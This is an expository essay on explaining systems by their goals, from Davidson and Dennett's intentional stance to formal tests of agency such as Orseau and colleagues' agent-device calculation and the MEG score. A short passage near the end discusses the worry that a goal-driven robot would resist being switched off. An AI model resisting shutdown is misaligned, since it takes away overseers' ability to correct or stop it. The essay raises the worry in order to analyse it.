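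Davidson himself gave a reason to doubt that a movement is intentional whenever a desire and a belief cause it. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused his hands to open, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson never found a way to say, without using the idea of intention, what kind of causing turns a movement into an action, and in the introduction to his essays he admits that an early footnote had been too optimistic about this. The example shows that the usual causal account is missing something, but the missing element might be a more specific kind of causal control.

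Under Kim's explanatory realism, Sehon's purposive explanations explain something only if they correspond to a relation in the world. If they do, Kim will ask how that relation is connected to the neural causes. If the hat had been at the hedge, the man would have gone there because light from it would have reached his eyes and changed what his brain did next. This fact about him seems to depend on his nervous system, whatever "in order to" means. Sehon can admit the dependence and still insist that the meaning of a purposive explanation is not causal. In that case both explanations hold, but they are not independent.

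Some philosophers go further and hold that a free choice has a purpose but no cause, a view Andrew Melnyk opposes in *Naturalism, Free Choices, and Conscious Experiences* (Internet Infidels, 2007). Melnyk holds that purposive explanations are causal explanations that cite a person's beliefs and desires. His opponents avoid Kim's problem only by denying that the choice has a complete causal explanation.

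### Minds and other goal-directed systems

Davidson's reply covers only minds, because the causes he describes are beliefs and desires. Sehon's reply is nearly as restricted, because he identifies an agent's goal by asking what it would make sense to do given what the agent believes. This method may work for a dog at a closed door, but it doesn't work for a thermostat or an embryo, which have no beliefs.

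Goldman's logical point about desires applies to anything. A thermostat's setting matters even though the current is enough to start the boiler, because if the dial had been at 15 in a room at 19 degrees, no current would have flowed. This example counts against *Malcolm's Argument*, which applies Malcolm's reasoning to machines and concludes that no machine can act autonomously, because everything a machine does has a complete mechanical explanation.

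Yablo's proportional causes, Woodward's interventions and List and Menzies's difference-makers also apply to systems without minds, including many that have no goals. Walsh's reply covers any goal-directed system that adjusts its means when its goal or circumstances change.

These general replies support explaining a system by its goal only where the goal covers more than any single mechanism does. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A single mechanism explains why its switch closes at 66 degrees and why it opens at 70, so the goal adds little for that one device. The goal adds much more for a lizard that warms itself by moving into the sun, pressing against a warm rock or turning its body to face the light, because these movements differ and we need the goal to say what they have in common.

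## Choosing the more economical explanation

We can say in one short sentence that the lizard is keeping warm, but describing the mechanisms behind its different movements would take many pages. Several philosophers and scientists have based a rule on this kind of simplification. The rule, which we can call the economy criterion, is to explain a system by its goals when that explanation is simpler than a mechanistic one and just as accurate. Some use the criterion only to choose an explanation, while others make the much bolder claim that we can use it to decide whether a system has goals at all.

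### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour using its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers intended. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

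Each stance usually takes less work than the one before but depends on more assumptions. A prediction about a clock from the design stance fails if the clock is broken. A prediction from the intentional stance can also fail because the system is less rational than we assumed. Suppose a chess program looks exactly six turns ahead and its opponent sets a trap that closes on the seventh. Anyone who expects the program to avoid the trap will be wrong, and will have to return to the design stance to see why.

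In a 1981 essay, Dennett imagined a contest between a human being and a Martian who predicts everything from physics. They hear a woman on the telephone ask her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the effects of an enormous number of physical interactions. The human knows nothing about most of these interactions, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

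### The beliefs of a thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar view through work on artificial intelligence. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he thought it legitimate to say that a machine has a belief or a want if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He found such statements most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

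McCarthy (1983) ascribed only three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He did not ascribe to it the belief that it is a thermostat. He chose this example because we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher John Searle, whom Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes, admired McCarthy's courage but disagreed with him, arguing that a mind needs more than formal processes because mental states have content. McCarthy claimed less than that a thermostat has a mind, since he ascribed mental qualities one at a time.

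Anyone who has a program's complete listing can in principle find out what it will do by simulating it, without any idea of belief. McCarthy gave six reasons for mentioning beliefs and goals anyway:

- We usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and what we do know about it may be easiest to express as a belief or goal.
- A simulation might be a billion times too slow.
- Beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
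- They may be easier to understand than the listing.
- A programmer can often trace a fault to a false belief, and then read only the part of the listing that produced it.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological. They come from limits on what we can find out and work out, and a being without those limits would not need them.

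In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) defines goal-oriented behaviour as "Behavior more easily explained via its effect than via its cause", and having a goal as exhibiting such behaviour. Elsewhere in the book he says that a kicked football is most economically explained by Newton's laws, the player who kicked it by her goal of maximising her team's score, and a heat-seeking missile by its goal of hitting its target.

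Tegmark also traces goals to the laws of physics, because light takes the quickest route and entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, tends towards a maximum. This fits badly with his treatment of the football, whose flight also obeys a principle of this kind. In *Will AI create a new form of life?*, Richer (2021) objects that the increase of entropy is a goal only metaphorically. He thinks Tegmark confuses describing a process by its end point with an individual pursuing its own goal and correcting its deviations from the path.

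### A stone, a thermostat and a chess computer

Suppose someone drops a stone from a height of 20 metres. If gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second per second, it lands after 2 seconds. If we say only that the stone wants to be on the ground, we can predict which way it will go but not how long it will take. To predict the time we have to add the law of gravity, and then we no longer need the want. Dennett made a similar point about a lectern, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but we could have predicted that without giving it beliefs or wants.

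An ordinary thermostat remains a borderline case, because the mechanical explanation ("it turns the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21") is hardly longer than the purposive one ("it keeps the room at about 20") and is more exact.

Predicting a chess computer's moves takes far less work if we assume that it is trying to win. Suppose its opponent leaves a queen where a pawn can take it safely. The computer may have thirty legal moves, but someone who knows the rules and makes this assumption will predict that it takes the queen. To make the same prediction from the program, we might have to work through millions of positions. From the physical stance, we would have to follow the charges in billions of transistors, and then start again for a rival program on a different chip.

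In a quieter position with five reasonable moves, however, we cannot predict which one the computer will choose from its goal, but we can from its program. The economy criterion compares equally accurate explanations, so it favours the goal only for cruder predictions, such as that the computer will choose one of the five.

### What an economical explanation saves

An explanation can be economical because it is short, because each prediction takes little computation, because using it requires few facts, or because people find it easy to grasp. "It always plays a perfect move" is a short description of an ideal chess player, but we can rarely use it to predict a move, because nobody can work out perfect play from most positions. A table of the right move for every position would give each prediction in one step, but would be far too long to write down.

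Explanations also differ in the facts they require, apart from how much computation they take. To predict from physics that a man will fetch his hat from the roof, we would need to know the state of his nervous system, and a faster computer would not supply that information. To predict it from his goal, we may only need to have seen the hat blow away. We therefore can't say which explanation is more economical until we specify what we want to use less of, such as computation or information.

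How easily people grasp an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is true. In 2009, the psychologists Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations. Some students had to answer very quickly, some had a little longer, and the rest could take their time. Students under time pressure accepted more false purpose-based explanations, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. They did not make comparable errors on the control statements, so carelessness alone does not explain the result.

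Explaining the sun's heat by its purpose is short and easy to understand, but the sun would shine just as brightly on a lifeless planet. The experiment suggests that even educated adults are drawn to explanations based on purpose and need time to reject them. Wolfram remarks in *Teleology* that young children almost universally project purposes onto nature. If a machine's goal seems obvious to us, the same tendency may be the reason.

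### What Ockham's razor can decide

Scientists often use Ockham's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. It applies to hypotheses that conflict. Suppose the heating in a house comes on at seven every morning. One hypothesis is that a timer switches it on. Another is that the timer broke last year and a neighbour now comes in each morning to press the switch. If nobody has checked, we should prefer the first hypothesis, and if it is true, the second is false.

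"The metal strip closed the circuit" and "it came on to warm the room" do not conflict in this way. They are more like two descriptions of a cup of tea, one giving its temperature as 60 degrees and the other listing the position and speed of every molecule. The first is much more economical, and we can use it to judge whether the tea is drinkable, but the list is still true. Similarly, if a goal is the most economical explanation of a chess computer's move, that is a reason to mention the goal but not to deny that the transistors produced the move.

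A short mechanical explanation also doesn't show that a system has no purpose. A full mechanical description of a thermostat may be as short as a statement of its goal, but the thermostat may still be directed at a temperature. Someone who accepts Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion will still ask whether both explanations can be complete and independent, but the length of the explanations doesn't affect the answer.

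Occam's razor applies when a goal-based explanation and a mechanistic one lead to different predictions. Suppose one person says a chess computer is trying to win, and another says it only copies moves from a book of old games. They may agree about the first ten moves, but they will disagree once the game reaches a position that isn't in the book. Until then, simplicity may be a reason to favor one explanation.

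### Whether a useful goal is a real one

Attributing a goal to a system can help us predict its behaviour, but that doesn't show that the system really has the goal. Instrumentalists treat the goal only as a tool for prediction. Sailors can similarly navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, although no such sphere exists. Realists require more than successful prediction. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a version of realism in which a system has a goal only if some state inside it represents the goal and helps to cause its behaviour.

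Dennett told of a chess-program designer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no explicit rule to do this, and the habit came from how its parts worked together. If beliefs and goals must each have their own internal representation, the designer's remark was at best a loose way of speaking.

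In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett took a position between realism of this kind and instrumentalism. He held that data contain a pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by listing every item. For example, an image made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits (yes-or-no choices) to send dot by dot. If the image shows broad stripes with nine dots the wrong colour, we can describe the stripes briefly and add the positions of the nine dots, at about ten bits each. The stripes are there whether or not anyone notices them. If each dot is black or white at random, we can rarely do better than the full list.

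Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid where a simple rule about neighbouring squares determines whether each square is on or off at the next step. One group of five squares, known as a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. We can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares along the diagonal, without applying the rule to each square 400 times. Gliders aren't part of the rule, and if the glider runs into something we may have to go back to the rule. Dennett thought beliefs and goals were patterns like this in what people and machines do.

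McCarthy made a related point with an example of two ski instructors. One says that a pupil fell because he did not bend his knees, and the other says it was because he did not put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can do so because they share a theory of skiing, which they use to work out what would have happened if the pupil had bent his knees and everything else had stayed the same. McCarthy thought that "deliberate action" similarly has a definite meaning within an approximate theory, but may seem to lose it if we try to define the term by complete states of the world.

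One objection, which Dennett credited to Robert Nozick, is that goals would then depend on who is looking. Sufficiently clever Martians might understand people as easily as engineers understand thermostats, and would never need to mention our goals. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can place an order by telephone or in writing, and a Martian who predicted every movement of the broker's fingers could still fail to see that both actions place the same order.

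On Dennett's view, two observers who tolerate different errors may find different patterns in the same person's behaviour and predict it equally well overall. He accepted that there might then be no further fact about which of them had found the person's real beliefs, a conclusion many people will find hard to accept about themselves.

A glider and the sailors' sphere both give good predictions, so usefulness alone does not distinguish them. They differ because the sphere does not exist, while we can talk about gliders without believing anything false about the squares. Whether a goal is real therefore depends partly on what we claim when we ascribe it. If we claim only that a system reaches an outcome across a range of conditions, successful predictions across that range are good evidence, but they are weaker evidence that a part of the system represents the outcome.

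### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that he thought would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour, keeping only those in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might choose the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

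For an hour, the machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until we find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his example raises the same problem for goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha would have wanted to humour her nephew. Then the shortest explanation of the machine's replies is that it wants to humour him, because otherwise we could predict them only from the list. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If "economical" means short,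 the explanation by goal is much more economical, although the machine only looks up its replies in the list.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build such a machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This answer also works against Tegmark's definition of having a goal, but it has less force against someone who uses economy as a practical guide to machines that people can build. A defender of the definition could add that the system must avoid searches that grow explosively with the length of the task. Block replies that adding this condition concedes that the internal process matters.

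Dennett's view suggests a different answer. The replies form a pattern that a wish to humour a nephew describes well. The pattern exists because the programmers imagined someone with that wish and wrote down what she would say. The wish therefore helps explain the replies, but as something the programmers had in mind when they made the list. Looking for the more economical explanation helps us find the pattern, but we need to know the machine's history and how it works to tell whether the goal is the machine's own.

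### A robot that shoots at blue things

Scott Alexander's 2011 essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that someone could build. It moves forward, sweeps the area with a camera, fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold, and then moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects. Perhaps a government department built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

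Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. To remove the blue, the robot should destroy the projector, but it fires through the hologram instead, every time it enters the room. If someone covers its camera with a lens that makes yellow look blue, the robot does not resist, and it then shoots at yellow things. Adding a module with human intelligence and teaching it how projectors work would not help, because the program that fires the laser does not use that knowledge.

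We could still attribute a goal to the robot by saying that it minimises whatever looks blue to its present camera, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, adding complications until a description matches what we have already seen. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program and does not choose actions for their results. On his view, only the department ever had the goal of destroying blue things.

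Failure in strange conditions does not prove that a system has no goal. If we hold a candle near a thermostat, the boiler stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. Tegmark points out that animals evolved rules of thumb, which fail in situations the animals did not evolve for, so insects fly into candle flames and rats eat tasty poison. Nagel's test of plasticity works better. A hungry rat will look for another route to food if we block the first, but the robot keeps firing at the hologram.

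Once we know the robot's program, the economy criterion gives the right answer, because the program is only slightly longer than "it destroys blue objects" and correctly predicts what the robot will do with the hologram and the lens. If someone has seen the robot only among ordinary blue objects, both descriptions fit everything she has observed, but they predict different responses to the hologram. She can reasonably use Ockham's razor to choose between them, but she would then choose the shorter description, which is wrong.

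## Calculating which explanation is more economical

Someone watching the blue-shooting robot has to judge by eye which description of it is simpler. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces that judgement with a calculation. It uses a record of what a system received and did to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, which we describe by its goal, rather than a device, which we describe by its reactions.

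### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

At each step the system receives an input and returns an output. A device is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". More generally, it gives a probability for each possible output, given the inputs and outputs so far.

We describe an agent by a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets a goal. To predict what the system will do, we also need a model of its surroundings, so that we can work out which output would lead to the most utility in the long run. We then assume that the system usually chooses that output but sometimes makes a mistake. Since we don't know the error rate in advance, we average over every rate from 0 to 1.

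Both descriptions produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The calculation compares two ways of writing down a policy, so a system can count as an agent without doing any planning.

There are many possible devices and many possible goals. Orseau and colleagues give every device a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiply it by the probability that this device would have produced the observed outputs. They add up the results to get one figure, D, for all devices, and find a figure A for agents in the same way. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the system is an agent

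A / (A + D).

For example, if A is 0.009 and D is 0.001, the probability is 0.9. One hypothesis that fits is not enough to produce a high value. If only one of a million equally weighted devices predicts the behaviour, D is at most a millionth.

### From probabilities to lengths

Economy affects the calculation only through the weights. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a hypothesis a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write it as a computer program, so each extra bit halves its weight.

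Suppose a device takes 60 bits to describe and predicts every output with certainty. Its weight is 2^−60 and it gives the outputs a probability of 1, so the product is 2^−60. A goal takes 20 bits to describe, but it leaves some outputs open and gives the ones that occurred a probability of 2^−30. Its product is 2^−20 × 2^−30 = 2^−50, which favors the goal by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Adding up bits gives the same answer. Specifying which of the open outputs occurred takes another 30 bits, so the description by goal takes 50 bits and the description by device takes 60. This total is called the description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and then the data, given the hypothesis.

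Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a system that is natural to describe by a goal. Its policy network plays at a high level even without the program's search through future moves, just by reacting to the board. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

They did not run the calculation on AlphaGo, because it requires knowing the best moves in each position, which nobody can work out. The answer would also depend on how many games they included. Suppose the network takes 30 million bits to write down and predicts its own moves exactly, while the goal takes hardly any bits but leaves 300 bits of each game unexplained. Describing ten games then takes about 3,000 bits using the goal and 30 million using the network. The two descriptions are equally long at 100,000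 games, and beyond that the one using the network is shorter. A short but imperfect description by goal does best when we have seen only a moderate amount of behaviour.

### The triangle and the balloons

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues built a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenter chooses. The devices react to the triangle's last move and to whatever is in the square ahead, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of a quarter. The observer starts with no preference among the goals or among the ways a device might react, and the experiments didn't measure program lengths.

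Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of D or A with its sign changed, so a smaller number means a better description. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The last column converts the difference between the two results into odds.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | nearly 300 million to 1 for a device |
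| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took a slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Changed goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

For the straight route, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. The odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

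We can roughly reconstruct the figure for circling. When a device meets a situation for the first time, the calculation gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move there every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A triangle going round a block of four open squares meets four situations about six times each in 25 steps, so describing its moves this way takes about 18.1 nats. Guessing each move at random would take 1.39 nats a step, or 34.7 in all. Describing the circling by a goal takes 37.48 nats, which is worse than guessing.

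This comparison also shows that the result for random movement means little. The triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and guessing those steps would take 138.6 nats. Both descriptions need more than that, but the calculation still favours a device by 12 to 1 because it includes only those two descriptions. A high probability for one of them does not mean that it explains the behaviour well.

On the slow route the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, yet the odds for an agent are higher than they are for the straight route. The odds measure how much evidence there is for describing the triangle by a goal, not how well it pursues that goal, and this evidence tends to grow with the length of the path.

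In the fourth experiment, the triangle headed for one balloon and turned towards another before it got there. If the agent's goal is not allowed to change, the description by agent takes 92.14 nats. That is 27.7 more than the description by device, so the odds would be about a trillion to 1 for a device. If changes are allowed, the odds favour an agent instead. This does not make every path fit an agent, because each change of goal adds to the description. A change at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats, which is more than guessing three moves at random would add, so changing the goal every two or three steps saves nothing.

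The comparison is somewhat uneven because the calculation uses the whole map to find the best move for each goal, while a device can use only its last move and the contents of the next square. A device with a map might have described the straight route just as well.

### Whose priors, goals and language

An observer who does not start with even odds will reach a different answer. If she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the triangle is a device, she will be almost undecided after seeing the straight route.

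The result also depends on the list of goals. When the triangle followed the walls, the calculation classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues think this is right because a simple reaction describes the behaviour, though they admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. The calculation could not have found that goal, because it was not on the list. But adding goals lowers the starting weight of each one. With 4,000 equally weighted goals instead of four, each would start with a thousandth of its former weight. This would lower the agent explanation's score by 6.9 nats and cancel its lead on the straight route, unless some of the new goals also fitted the path.

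Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative. The probability is subjective and takes the observer's background knowledge into account. That is a reasonable reply if we want to know how a particular observer should describe a system. It is less helpful for deciding whether the system has a goal, since two observers can get different answers from the same path without either making a mistake.

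Program length depends on the programming language, so using it to set the weights is less neutral than it may seem. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity belongs to the form of a description, not to what it describes. In a language with a separate word for every possible behaviour, every behaviour would be equally simple. He cites Jan Leike's result that claims about the performance of AIXI, a theoretical learner that prefers short programs, depend on the machine chosen for measuring length. Bennett also argues that simplicity correlates with successful prediction in practice because processes such as natural selection favour languages that express widely useful rules briefly.

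The choice of language matters more here than in most comparisons of description length. Switching languages changes lengths by at most the length of a program that translates between them, which usually hardly matters if there is enough evidence. But the amount by which an agent description can be shorter than the best device description is also limited by the length of one program. One possible device is a program that takes any utility function and works out what an agent with that goal would do, so we can rewrite any agent as a device by adding this planner. If the planner takes 500 bits, the agent description can never be more than about 500 bits shorter, however long we watch. In a language with a built-in planner, the difference could almost disappear.

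Orseau and colleagues suggest a different set of weights, the speed prior, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Programs for devices that plan would then be penalised heavily, which would widen the gap between the two kinds of description. But the calculation doesn't penalise the time an agent spends planning, so almost everything might now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of each utility function twice. This may work, but the theory gives no reason for choosing twice over some other multiple.

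### Beliefs that fit any behaviour

In the grid calculation, the map is fixed and only the goal is unknown. Finding a goal that fits is much easier if we can also choose what the system believes about its surroundings. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider a system's entire input-output behaviour, including its responses to inputs it never receives. They pair this behaviour with an imagined environment in which "success" may occur at each step. A system is optimal for this environment if no other behaviour would give a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The environment represents what an observer says the system believes, so it need not resemble the real one.

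In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system is optimal for some environment. This is easy to show, because if success is impossible whatever a system does, no behaviour can do better than any other. They also prove that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour for some environment. They construct this environment by supposing that any departure from the system's actual behaviour leads to a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. For example, we could say that Dennett's lectern stands still because it believes that the slightest movement would make success permanently impossible.

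Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal. If tossing a coin between left and right gives the best chance of success, always going left or always going right must do at least as well, because the coin toss's chance of success is the average of theirs.

The theorem defeats any test that checks only whether some combination of beliefs and goals would make a system's behaviour rational. McGregor and colleagues present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' attempt to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. A defender can reply that the doom environment is not economical. Describing it means stating everything the system does, which takes at least about as many bits as describing the device, so weights of 2^−ℓ would count against it. I think this reply works, but it means that only the weights exclude trivial beliefs, and the weights depend on the language used for the descriptions.

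McGregor and colleagues agree that explaining a real system by such a belief would rarely be fruitful. Their framework identifies which attributions are consistent with the behaviour, but not which are better. They suspect that studying agents whose memory and other resources are limited will lead to a way to rank them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. They stress that the observer imposes this model from outside and that the model may be trivial.

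### Checking the beliefs against the machinery

We could also narrow down the possible beliefs by looking at the system's internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a test for interpretations that assign each internal state a belief, in the form of probabilities for some hidden facts. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot directly see the state of the world.) When an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The system's outputs must also be the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs.

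One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. We interpret the number as the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1 and not position 2. (The switch is my addition, to make the example easier to picture.) Suppose the number is 0.5. In this state the machine gives output 2, and according to the interpretation two things then happen:

- The switch moves. It ends up in position 1 with probability 0.5 if it was there already, and with probability 0.4 if it was in position 2.
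- The machine receives an input. It is input 1 with probability 0.9 if the switch is now in position 1, and with probability 0.4 if it is in position 2.

Before the input arrives, the probability of position 1 should therefore be 0.45. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule raises it to

0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine's rule for changing its state also takes it from 0.5 to 0.648. If the rule had taken it to 0.3 instead, this interpretation would have failed.

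The test requires only consistency, so a machine can pass even if there is no switch and it is badly wrong about its surroundings. Unlike Orseau and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo don't compare how well different descriptions predict behavior, but they need to know how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. They also require exact updating by Bayes' rule, so a system that only approximates it fails.

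Requiring consistency rules out many interpretations but probably not the trivial ones. McGregor and colleagues show that a system that is optimal for an imagined environment now will also be optimal at the next step for a suitably updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. This also holds for the doom environment, so the interpretation that the lectern is afraid of moving can remain consistent from one moment to the next.

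### If its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' method, which is based on compressing a system's behaviour. The first is that it considers only what a system actually does, so it might class a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size and in the right place to block a pipe. The second is that the method can't help when there are very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "left" is already as short as a description can be, so describing the system by a goal can't make the description shorter.

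The second objection is sound. The rock is a less convincing example, because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description of a goal. Under a reasonable set of weights, the rock would count as a device. The point about actual behaviour applies better to Block's conversation machine, which has no short mechanical description.

Kenton and colleagues propose a different test. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

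0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose we now make the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing left now gives it a 0.7 chance, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. The rock, by contrast, would not change if someone widened the pipe.

More experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If we make the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse is, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

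Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. This is a stricter test than opening a window to see whether a thermostat makes up the lost heat. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so by their definition it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

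The test's result is relative to the variables the investigator includes. If she leaves the cheese out of her model and records only where the mouse ends up, the method will label that position as what the mouse values. She also has to give the system a chance to detect each change, because an animal that has not noticed the new ice will behave as before.

Orseau and colleagues could adopt part of this proposal by changing the grid and including the triangle's new path in the calculation. If the magenta balloon moved and the triangle followed it, the odds that the triangle is an agent would rise. The two approaches can still disagree. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's policy network would keep playing for more territory. Describing the network by its goal fits its ordinary games well, but the network does not adapt, so under Kenton and colleagues'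 definition it is not an agent after training. The network and its training process together are an agent, because training under the new rules would have produced a network that played differently.

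## Inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour

People who build or oversee an AI system can see what it has done, but they usually want to know what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Correctly identifying its goal can help them predict that. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically, so we could say that either is trying to win. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program will still play perfectly, but the second will lose to almost anyone.

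A familiar worry about advanced AI rests on predicting a system's behaviour from its goal. A robot can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, so if fetching coffee is really its goal, we should expect it to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even if nobody has tried yet. An essay that discusses this worry also argues that we tend to assume a goal when we don't know how a system works, because we have no better way to predict it. In those cases, it argues, we should be much less sure of our predictions about extreme situations.

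### A mouse at a fork

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone does not predict exact actions, because a system can pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name.) MEG is the score of whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

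MEG = max over m of E( Σ ( log₂ m(d) − log₂ (1/n) ) ).

Here m is one of the policies, d is the action the system takes at a decision, m(d) is the probability of that action under m, and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The score is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

Suppose a mouse stands at a fork with cheese on the left or the right, each equally likely. It can tell where the cheese is and goes to that side 90 per cent of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. This policy gives the mouse's usual choice a probability of 0.9 and its mistakes a probability of 0.1, so on average it scores

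0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits.

Random guessing scores log₂ ½, or −1 bit. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 1 bit, and one that went there 80 per cent of the time would have an MEG of 0.28. The prediction has to allow for mistakes, because if we assumed that the mouse never made any, a single wrong turn would have a probability of zero and the prediction would score minus infinity.

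MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Over 20 trials, 0.53 bits a trial adds up to 10.6 bits, which favours a cheese-seeking mouse over a randomly moving one by about 1,600 to 1. But MEG only compares the goal with chance, so a clockwork mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.53 bits. Orseau and colleagues compared the goal with mechanical rules.

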